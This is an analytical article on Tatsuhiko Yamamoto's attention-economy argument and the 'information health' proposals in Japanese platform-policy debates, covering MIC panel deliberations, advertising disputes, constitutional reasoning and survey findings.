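For the fifth meeting, in December 2023, the secretariat sorted members' opinions by theme and listed the attention economy, filter bubbles and echo chambers first among the current problems. According to MIC's minutes, an official then read out a view attributed to Yamamoto, that the business model was a "structural factor" threatening soundness.

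At the same meeting another member, Kurosaka, also spoke of whack-a-mole and credited the analysis of the attention economy to Wu. Kurosaka saw nothing wrong with seeking attention or earning money from information, but argued that the two have become so closely tied that people seek attention merely for the money. Kurosaka hoped that policies aimed at these incentives would conflict less with free speech than policies aimed at posts. The lawyer Ochiai, who had mapped the flows of money, data and content for the panel, thought the single label "attention economy" might mislead, since platforms, advertisers and publishers have different incentives in different situations.

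Yamamoto presented his full argument in January 2024. He wanted advertisers to judge content by its safety and reliability as well as by page views, and to check where their advertisements appeared. He also wanted news organisations to offer a refuge from the attention economy and to scrutinise the power of platforms as they scrutinise governments. Asked about "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting personal data to predict and steer behaviour, he said that it overlapped with the attention economy and that both relied on profiling, according to the minutes of the sixth meeting.

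Yamamoto had acknowledged that people never make decisions in a vacuum, so the lawyer Mori asked how to tell good influences on a decision from bad ones. Yamamoto replied that he had ideas about this and that the question would need a great deal of debate, but the meeting was short of time and he did not explain them. Without a way to distinguish good influences from bad ones, any well-written headline could count as a "seizure" of attention.

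The study group's draft report, published in the summer of 2024, resembles Yamamoto's slides in several ways, though others had raised similar ideas. One of its highest principles was the "substantive guarantee" of free expression and the right to know, and Yamamoto had used "substantive guarantee of the freedom to know" as a heading. But the Supreme Court had already written of satisfying the right to know "substantively" in a 2017 judgment on the broadcaster NHK. The draft also treated people's "cognitive domain" as something to protect, an idea the privacy scholar Kaori Ishii had spoken about just before Yamamoto's presentation. One chapter dealt with directing advertisements to high-quality media, and an industry body had given the panel its own list of content unfit to carry advertisements.

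The draft gave the state a larger role than Yamamoto's slides did. In the slides, he ruled out direct or excessive government intervention and gave the state supporting tasks, such as education and making platforms accountable. The draft concluded that voluntary efforts by companies were not enough. The working group under Yamamoto proposed a government-designed framework in which large platforms would assess and reduce the harm their services might do to information distribution.

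### The dispute over advertising

The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the draft mixed up advertising and false information. The complaint concerns a central point of Yamamoto's argument, because advertising income links the two. If a false post about an earthquake earns its author a share of X's advertising revenue, a policy on false information that ignores advertising does not address the financial motive for posting it.

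The association has a stronger case on advertisements that are themselves fraudulent, such as those using a celebrity's face without permission. These cause harm through their content rather than through what their fees fund, so a rule against one problem may not address the other. In its comments on the draft, the association also argued that advertisers should bear the main responsibility for what they publish, and that platforms could face claims for damages if they removed advertisements without good reason. It worried that official talk of "quality" would lead the state to judge content. Yamamoto shares that worry, but his proposal to reward reliable content still requires someone to decide what is reliable.

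The successor panel went on to consider regulating recommendation systems. Its 2025 draft interim report discussed three duties for platforms:

- to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations;
- to offer a display that does not depend on profiling;
- to let users change the settings at any time.

The panel based these duties on the right and freedom to know, and one option was to impose them by law. In 2022, Toriumi and Yamamoto had called for users to control how far platforms personalise their feeds. But the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling, so European law explains the panel's proposal at least as well as Toriumi and Yamamoto's work does.

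In its comments on the interim draft, the association warned that such rules would be costly, expose trade secrets and make services less convenient. It also feared that people would spend less time on the services, which Yamamoto could see as a sign of success.

For other risks, the draft proposed a "self-regulatory" code of conduct by the end of 2025. MIC would help companies write the code and would monitor their compliance, and the government would consider legislation if they did too little. The association asked how this could count as self-regulation. The same question applies to Yamamoto's preference for indirect state support, since companies may treat a ministry's advice as an order when legislation is the alternative.

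### Captive consumers

In his April 2024 presentation, Yamamoto applied the argument to consumer law. Japanese law lets consumers cancel some contracts if a seller pressured them by refusing to leave or by preventing them from leaving. He argued that these rules are based on the outdated assumptions that the seller confines customers physically and that customers know something is wrong. A "dark pattern", an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, can trap them without their noticing. One example is a subscription that is easy to start and very hard to cancel. Yamamoto complained that consumer groups still focused on disputes over online purchases, where the victims know they have a grievance.

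Yamamoto compared app users to the passengers in a Japanese lawsuit over audio advertisements on the underground. The comparison is imperfect because passengers cannot get off between stations, whereas anyone can close an app. To call app users captive, he has to show that an app's design weakens their ability to stop using it, so this part of his argument depends heavily on the psychology of System 1.

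The slides also cover EU rules, including a ban on profiling-based advertisements to users whom a platform knows to be minors. Yamamoto asked whether Japan was a "profiling heaven" by comparison. He proposed a combination of law, technology and education, modeled on Odysseus, who knew he could not resist the Sirens' song and ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. This is a more realistic picture of autonomy than one in which people simply resist temptation, and it allows for rules that help them keep to their earlier decisions. The presentation gave Yamamoto an opportunity to influence the commission's panel, but it is not evidence that the panel adopted his argument.

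### Does the internet divide society?

MIC's footnotes omit Tatsuo Tanaka and Satoshi Hamaya's *The Internet Does Not Divide Society* (2019), whose title states their position. Toriumi and Yamamoto have not tried to refute the book. They cited it in 2022 when calling for careful research, and *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi, Yamamoto et al., 2024), version 2.1 of the Joint Statement, kept the same note.

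If Tanaka and Hamaya are right, feeds do not drive citizens into hostile camps, and that part of Yamamoto's argument about democracy fails. The rest is unaffected, because advertising can reward false posts even if nobody's politics become more extreme, and an app can take up more of a person's evening than they wanted without changing how they vote.

Another possible cause of online rumours and abuse is that far more people can now publish. Toriumi and Yamamoto begin their own account with this change, which they call a "big bang". Professional journalists once controlled most publishing, but now anyone can reach the public at almost no cost. Rumours and abuse could therefore spread even on a network with no advertising. The attention economy better explains why a platform might push such posts to the top of a feed, and why some people produce them for a living.

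Yamamoto accepts that newspapers and television also competed for attention, through circulation and ratings, but argues that sensational media used to occupy only a corner of public life. People had to go out and buy a sports paper or an occult magazine, whereas the same kind of stimulation now surrounds them.

### What would justify state intervention?

In 2026, the constitutional scholar Kento Yamamoto adopted Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's definition of the attention economy and credited him. But Kento Yamamoto treats the definition as a description of the problem, which does not by itself entitle the state to act. The constitutional ground for state action affects how far the state may go and by what means.

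Kento Yamamoto starts with the usual reason for keeping the state out, the theory that truth emerges from a free market of ideas. On this theory, free speech is valuable for its results, and non-intervention is only a means to them. Non-intervention may have worked in the age of print, when professionals did most of the writing and readers had time to weigh what they read, but it need not work everywhere. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's "competition of stimuli" fits this argument well because it gives a reason to think that the market of ideas no longer produces the results that justified leaving it alone.

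That would permit some kind of intervention but leave open which kind. The constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe offers one answer, arguing that the state must act when citizens receive too little of the information they need in a democracy. Kento Yamamoto finds this promising but notes that, taken to its conclusion, it could let the state regulate speech to promote policy goals as well as to prevent harm.

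He also looks to broadcasting, where the traditional grounds for special rules are the scarcity of frequencies and the influence of television. At the January 2024 meeting, Kurosaka asked whether the scarcity of human attention could also justify such rules. The media lawyer Eijirō Mizutani replied that Martha Minow of Harvard had suggested something similar in *Saving the News*. The analogy is imperfect because the state allocates frequencies and can attach conditions to a licence, but it does not allocate people's attention.

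### Has Yamamoto's view of regulation hardened?

In 2022 Toriumi and Yamamoto thought it too hasty to impose strict, uniform legal rules on platforms, because such rules might stifle innovation or lead to censorship. In version 2.1 of their statement, from October 2024, Toriumi and colleagues still considered a hard-law approach neither appropriate nor effective "at this stage". By then the statement had fifteen more co-authors, including employees of the advertising companies Dentsu and Dentsu Digital, so it may be more cautious than Yamamoto's own view.

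Yamamoto's other work suggests that his position has partly changed. In April 2024 he compared Japan unfavourably with the EU and put law first among his remedies. That summer the working group he headed proposed a government-designed framework for large platforms, though this was a collective decision. He has since called for a "Constitution for Technology". He has taken a harder line on profiling, transparency and manipulative design, but he still opposes direct government control of what people say online. The two are hard to separate, because any rule about how a feed ranks posts also affects whose speech people see.

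## Information health

Toriumi and Yamamoto's remedy for the attention economy starts from a comparison with food. In their slides for MIC on version 1.0 of the Joint Statement, they say the problem is hard to fix because nobody seems to lose from it in the short run. Platforms gain visits and users quickly find what they want, while false rumours and abuse slowly harm society as a whole. Many people who can afford to eat whatever they like restrain themselves for their health, and Toriumi and Yamamoto hope that people can learn to do the same with information.

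### Two definitions

Toriumi and colleagues define information health in version 1.0, from January 2022, as a state in which people have "acquired a certain degree of immunity (critical faculties) to fake news" through exposure to a well-balanced variety of information. They describe this definition as provisional in a note. In the summary, they instead use the term to mean an awareness of what balance of information is appropriate.

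In May 2023, *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech ver. 2.0* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) changed the definition of information health to a state in which each person enjoys the "health" they seek, within the information environment on which a democratic society depends. A note quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not merely the absence of disease. Immunity to false information remains, but only as one part of the definition. In *On the Release of "Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech ver. 2.0"*, Yamamoto told MIC that the change made the definition "more inclusive".

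The slides on version 1.0 had already suggested that there might be several healthy states, since one person avoids illness by eating well while another prefers to keep eating rich food and control the gout with medicine.

The new definition is less clear in the English translation of version 2.1. In the preamble, Toriumi and colleagues write of people's "desired state of well-being", which is close to the Japanese, but in the main definition they write "a satisfactory level of health" and leave out what the person wants.

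A reader might take only one party's newspaper, know that it is one-sided and prefer it that way. Under version 1.0 this reader is unhealthy, even if very good at spotting falsehoods, because the immunity has to come from a balanced diet. Under the Japanese text of version 2.0 the same reader is healthy, having found what he or she seeks. Under the English main definition, whether the reader is healthy depends on who decides what is satisfactory.

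Version 2.0 handles this reader well but has trouble with one who is content with a feed and doesn't know that an algorithm is filtering it. If health means getting what one seeks, this second reader seems healthy too. Yet the Joint Statement objects above all to such cases, where a business model gives people an unbalanced information diet without telling them.

A survey in the appendix to version 2.0 describes "healthy information consumption" as consuming what interests you while knowing that filter bubbles, echo chambers and fake news exist and that you may run into them. This description classifies both readers better than either official definition does, because the first reader meets it and the second does not. About 63 per cent of the 2,197 respondents agreed with the idea as the survey described it, which differs from the definition in the Joint Statement.

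### The freedom to know

The constitutional argument starts from the freedom to know. In *Repeta*, a 1989 case about taking notes in court, the Supreme Court derived this freedom from Article 21, which guarantees free expression. The court tied the freedom both to the development of each person's thoughts and personality and to the exchange of ideas in a democracy.

In his slides on version 1.0, Yamamoto stresses that the court wrote of "various" opinions. He also argues that this freedom gives the state a task. Japan has long used law to maintain a varied flow of information, for example by regulating broadcasters but not newspapers, and by letting publishers fix retail prices.

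By contrast, Article 13's right to pursue happiness protects what Toriumi and Yamamoto call the freedom to eat selectively, meaning to take in only the information one likes. In version 1.0 they mention this freedom briefly before returning to the importance of variety. In version 2.0 they say it bars the state from forcing anyone to consume varied information.

Article 25 guarantees "the minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living". Yamamoto again compares information with food. People may choose a short and indulgent life, but the state should help those who want to live healthily, as it does by requiring food labels. On this reading, the state must give citizens the opportunity to find varied information, without placing any obligation on them in return.

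This reading combines the three articles coherently, but its weakest part is the duty it places on the state. A freedom to take in various opinions does not by itself oblige anyone to supply them, and Toriumi and colleagues cite no judgment that applies Article 25 to information. Like Yamamoto's use of Article 13, the reading gives more support for allowing the state to act than for requiring it to.

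### Labels, checkups and diets

The first proposed tool is a content label modelled on the nutrition table on food packets. It would show who produced an item, when and for what purpose, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and how other people reacted. Toriumi and colleagues want a single figure as simple as a calorie count, but they have not worked out what an information calorie would be. Version 2.0 lists identifying the "nutrients" among its unfinished tasks.

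Large platforms would also publish a breakdown of what they show, such as the shares of politics, business, entertainment and sport on the front page. The model is Japanese broadcasting law, which requires a mix of programmes. When television stations renewed their licences in 2008, MIC required at least 10 per cent educational and 20 per cent cultural programming each week. Platforms would instead choose their own proportions.

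An "information checkup" would show users how varied and reliable their sources are. Two early forms existed by the time of the slides on version 1.0: a Yahoo! News questionnaire that let readers examine their own habits, and a tool from Toriumi's laboratory that compared the mix of communities in a user's Twitter timeline with the mix on Twitter as a whole. Because the tool measures distance from the average, it would miss the imbalance in a typical timeline if Twitter itself leaned one way.

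Version 2.0 adds an avatar that grows fat when its owner reads only sensational content and ends up sick in bed when the owner's information diet is one-sided.

Users who disliked their results could then go on a "digital diet", mainly by reducing the personalisation of their feeds. Toriumi and colleagues distinguish this diet from a digital detox because its aim is to read differently rather than stop reading. Users with serious problems could consult a specialist.

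As an exception to user control, platforms would switch to special algorithms during elections, disasters, pandemics and wars. In election mode they would reserve space for the parties' policies, give priority to trusted media and restrict political advertising aimed at narrow groups.

The most concrete of the tools is Originator Profile, which a Japanese research association is developing separately from the Joint Statement. The technology attaches verifiable information about the author or advertiser to a web page. An independent body confirms that the publisher exists and checks details such as its editorial policy. Readers can then see these details with a digital signature. This would make it harder to impersonate a newspaper, but it would not prevent a genuine newspaper from publishing a false story.

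### Who decides what is healthy?

Yamamoto conceded in his slides on version 1.0 that "healthy" and "unhealthy" are harder to define objectively for information than for the body. The 2023 definition leaves this difficulty to each individual, but the tools are still based on the old answer, that balance is healthy. An avatar that falls ill from a one-sided diet, for example, applies this standard whatever its owner wants. The same conflict appears in Toriumi and Yamamoto's slides on version 2.0, which recommend supplying "necessary" information instead of "wanted" information. Under the new definition, it is unclear who could decide what is necessary.

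The vagueness matters most when researchers try to measure information health. In version 2.1, Teppei Koguchi, a co-author of the Joint Statement, reports a March 2024 survey in which Japanese respondents rated the health of their own information consumption at 56.4 on average, on a scale where 50 represented the people around them. Koguchi sensibly warns that people may be overestimating themselves, but overestimation implies a standard of health independent of their own opinions, and version 2.0 does not provide one.

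The 2023 definition is vaguer for policy purposes than the one it replaced. A ministry could in principle test whether people recognise false stories, but hardly whether each person has attained the health they seek.

The wider definition of information health in version 2.0 better answers the charge of paternalism, because officials cannot easily declare citizens unhealthy if citizens set the standard themselves. The health metaphor invites this charge because doctors tell patients what is good for them, and a government that did the same with news would be steering opinion. Toriumi and colleagues recall in version 2.0 that the idea of health once became entangled with totalitarianism in Nazi Germany, and say that they widened the definition partly to reduce this risk.

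Both versions also say that the government must not define or impose information health, and warn of "information health fascism". They say it must not carry out digital diets either. Toriumi and Yamamoto thought it was too early for strict, uniform legislation on platforms.

These safeguards deal with the state better than with anyone else. In his slides on version 1.0, Yamamoto suggested that a platform might require a checkup before letting users post comments or choose the most personalised feed. People who wanted to join a discussion would then have to let their reading be examined, even though the state would not be compelling them. Version 2.0 is firmer, holding that nobody, above all the government, should force people to have a checkup. It suggests rewards instead, such as points that users could donate to local non-profit groups. For children, it openly proposes "paternalistic"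 algorithms, though with regard for their right to know.

Specialists would also have power, and Toriumi and colleagues warn that a digital diet could become a cover for "brainwashing". They consider certifying the people who offer one, and Yamamoto adds that users should be able to choose among several specialists. Certification would keep out some charlatans, but the certifying body would have to decide what good advice is, which brings back the problem of definition.

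Yamamoto's most defensible proposal for the state is to require platforms by law to disclose how they select content and to leave most other measures to the companies, with outsiders checking the results. Officials can enforce disclosure without ruling on which articles are good for people. If users could see how seriously each platform took their information health, platforms might compete over it.

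### From the Joint Statement into other documents

The Z Holdings panel that Yamamoto chaired soon adopted the term. Its interim report of June 2022 treats protecting readers' information health as an important task in an age of too much information. The report repeats the definition from version 1.0 and cites the Joint Statement in a footnote. The citation is weak evidence that the idea had persuaded anyone new, because Yamamoto chaired the panel and another member, Shinichi Yamaguchi, had co-signed the Joint Statement.

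Two months later the term appeared in an MIC report on broadcasting, in a sentence that Yamamoto quotes in his follow-up slides for the ministry. The sentence lists the values of broadcasting, among them reliable reporting, the "freedom to know" and the sharing of basic information about society. It then says that the digital age has raised expectations of broadcasters because these values help to secure information health across the whole information space. The sentence combines an unusual term with its constitutional argument seven months after the Joint Statement, so coincidence is very unlikely. It gives a reason to value broadcasters, but it places no duty on them.

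Yamamoto then described information health to MIC in a way that suited broadcasters better. Besides immunity, it now included access to content whose makers, principles and methods people can verify, and to the information they need when they need it. He asked the ministry to consider "prominence", or making trusted programmes easy to find on platforms. In return, broadcasters would keep their distance from the attention economy and let the public see how they report and edit.

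By March 2024 the company panel had moved away from the term. The recommendations in its final report do not use it, though they include several of the same tools. The panel recommended that LY Corporation help users judge who was behind a piece of content, possibly through Originator Profile, and consider labeling AI-generated content. It also recommended visibly separating fact from opinion and rewarding content by measures other than page views.

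These are recommendations to a company, which may ignore them. LY Corporation had taken voluntary steps on its services, including literacy courses, support for fact-checkers and a system that ranks more varied comments higher on Yahoo! News. Toriumi and colleagues cite some of Yahoo's work as helpful to information health, but not all of it can be a result of their idea, because Yahoo's engineers had described a model for ranking constructive comments in 2019, almost three years before version 1.0. The company also had a commercial motive. It had told the panel that action against false information makes its advertising space more valuable.

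The Yomiuri Shimbun used the term "information health" in a headline about a survey of Japan, the United States and South Korea that it conducted with Yamaguchi in December 2023. The survey measured respondents' habits of checking information. According to Yamaguchi's summary in version 2.1, 77.3 per cent of Japanese respondents at least sometimes took one of nine steps to check information that interested them, compared with 92.5 per cent of Americans and 94.7 per cent of South Koreans.

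Toriumi and colleagues propose a market in which advertisers pay more for space beside certified media, so that higher-quality media earn more. The Dentsu employees among the co-authors could introduce the idea to the industry, but it had made little progress by October 2024. In version 2.1, Yuya Suzuki, formerly of BuzzFeed Japan, was still asking media companies and others to discuss whether "nutritional labeling" was feasible.

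None of these documents creates a legal duty to protect information health. Version 2.1 does present a binding law, the smartphone software competition act of June 2024, as a step towards transparency. Among other things, the act stops companies from favouring their own services in search results without good reason. However, the act is about competition, and lawmakers had ample reason to pass it without any theory of information health.

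### Does it favour established media?

Newspapers and broadcasters have much to gain from the idea that their content is nutritious. Version 1.0 calls for platforms to carry content from "newspapers and other existing media in which people can trust", and for the government to intervene when such media lack bargaining power. Prominence would give them better positions on the screen, and certification could bring them more advertising money. Several people who co-wrote version 2.0 worked for media companies. Small websites and freelance reporters might find certification too expensive, and readers might then take the missing label as a warning.

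The Joint Statement also criticises the established media. Toriumi and colleagues blame them for chasing page views and for spreading social media rumours by reporting on them. Suzuki goes further, describing newsrooms that cut reporting staff, set page-view quotas and neglect investigations in favour of celebrity gossip. In 2022, the Z Holdings panel suggested that platforms promote good freelance journalists whom the mass media had overlooked.

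These replies show that Toriumi and Yamamoto do not regard every established newspaper as healthy. Whether their tools would treat newcomers fairly depends on undecided details, such as the cost of certification and who sets the criteria. A label that any outlet can obtain and that describes how the outlet works is easier to defend than a rule that puts broadcasters at the top of the feed simply for being broadcasters.

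### Measured effects

To persuade platforms, the slide deck on version 2.0 reports that users who read a wider variety of articles were significantly more likely to keep using the service, with an estimated effect of 0.28 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021. If this is right, a platform need not lose business by recommending varied content. But continued use measures loyalty to the platform, which the attention economy rewards. The result does not show that these readers were better at recognising false stories.

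Public awareness of echo chambers and filter bubbles has barely changed. In the November 2022 survey, about 73 per cent of respondents had never heard of echo chambers and 69 per cent had never heard of filter bubbles. In Koguchi's March 2024 survey of 757 people, only 12.7 per cent knew and understood the term "echo chamber", and 11.6 per cent knew and understood "filter bubble". Earlier surveys had put the figure at around 15 per cent, and Koguchi sees no significant change over three years, although the samples differed. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, awareness ranged from 18.5 to 39.7 per cent.

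Koguchi also estimated that people would pay about 100 to 200 yen a month for hypothetical apps that removed filter bubbles and fake news.
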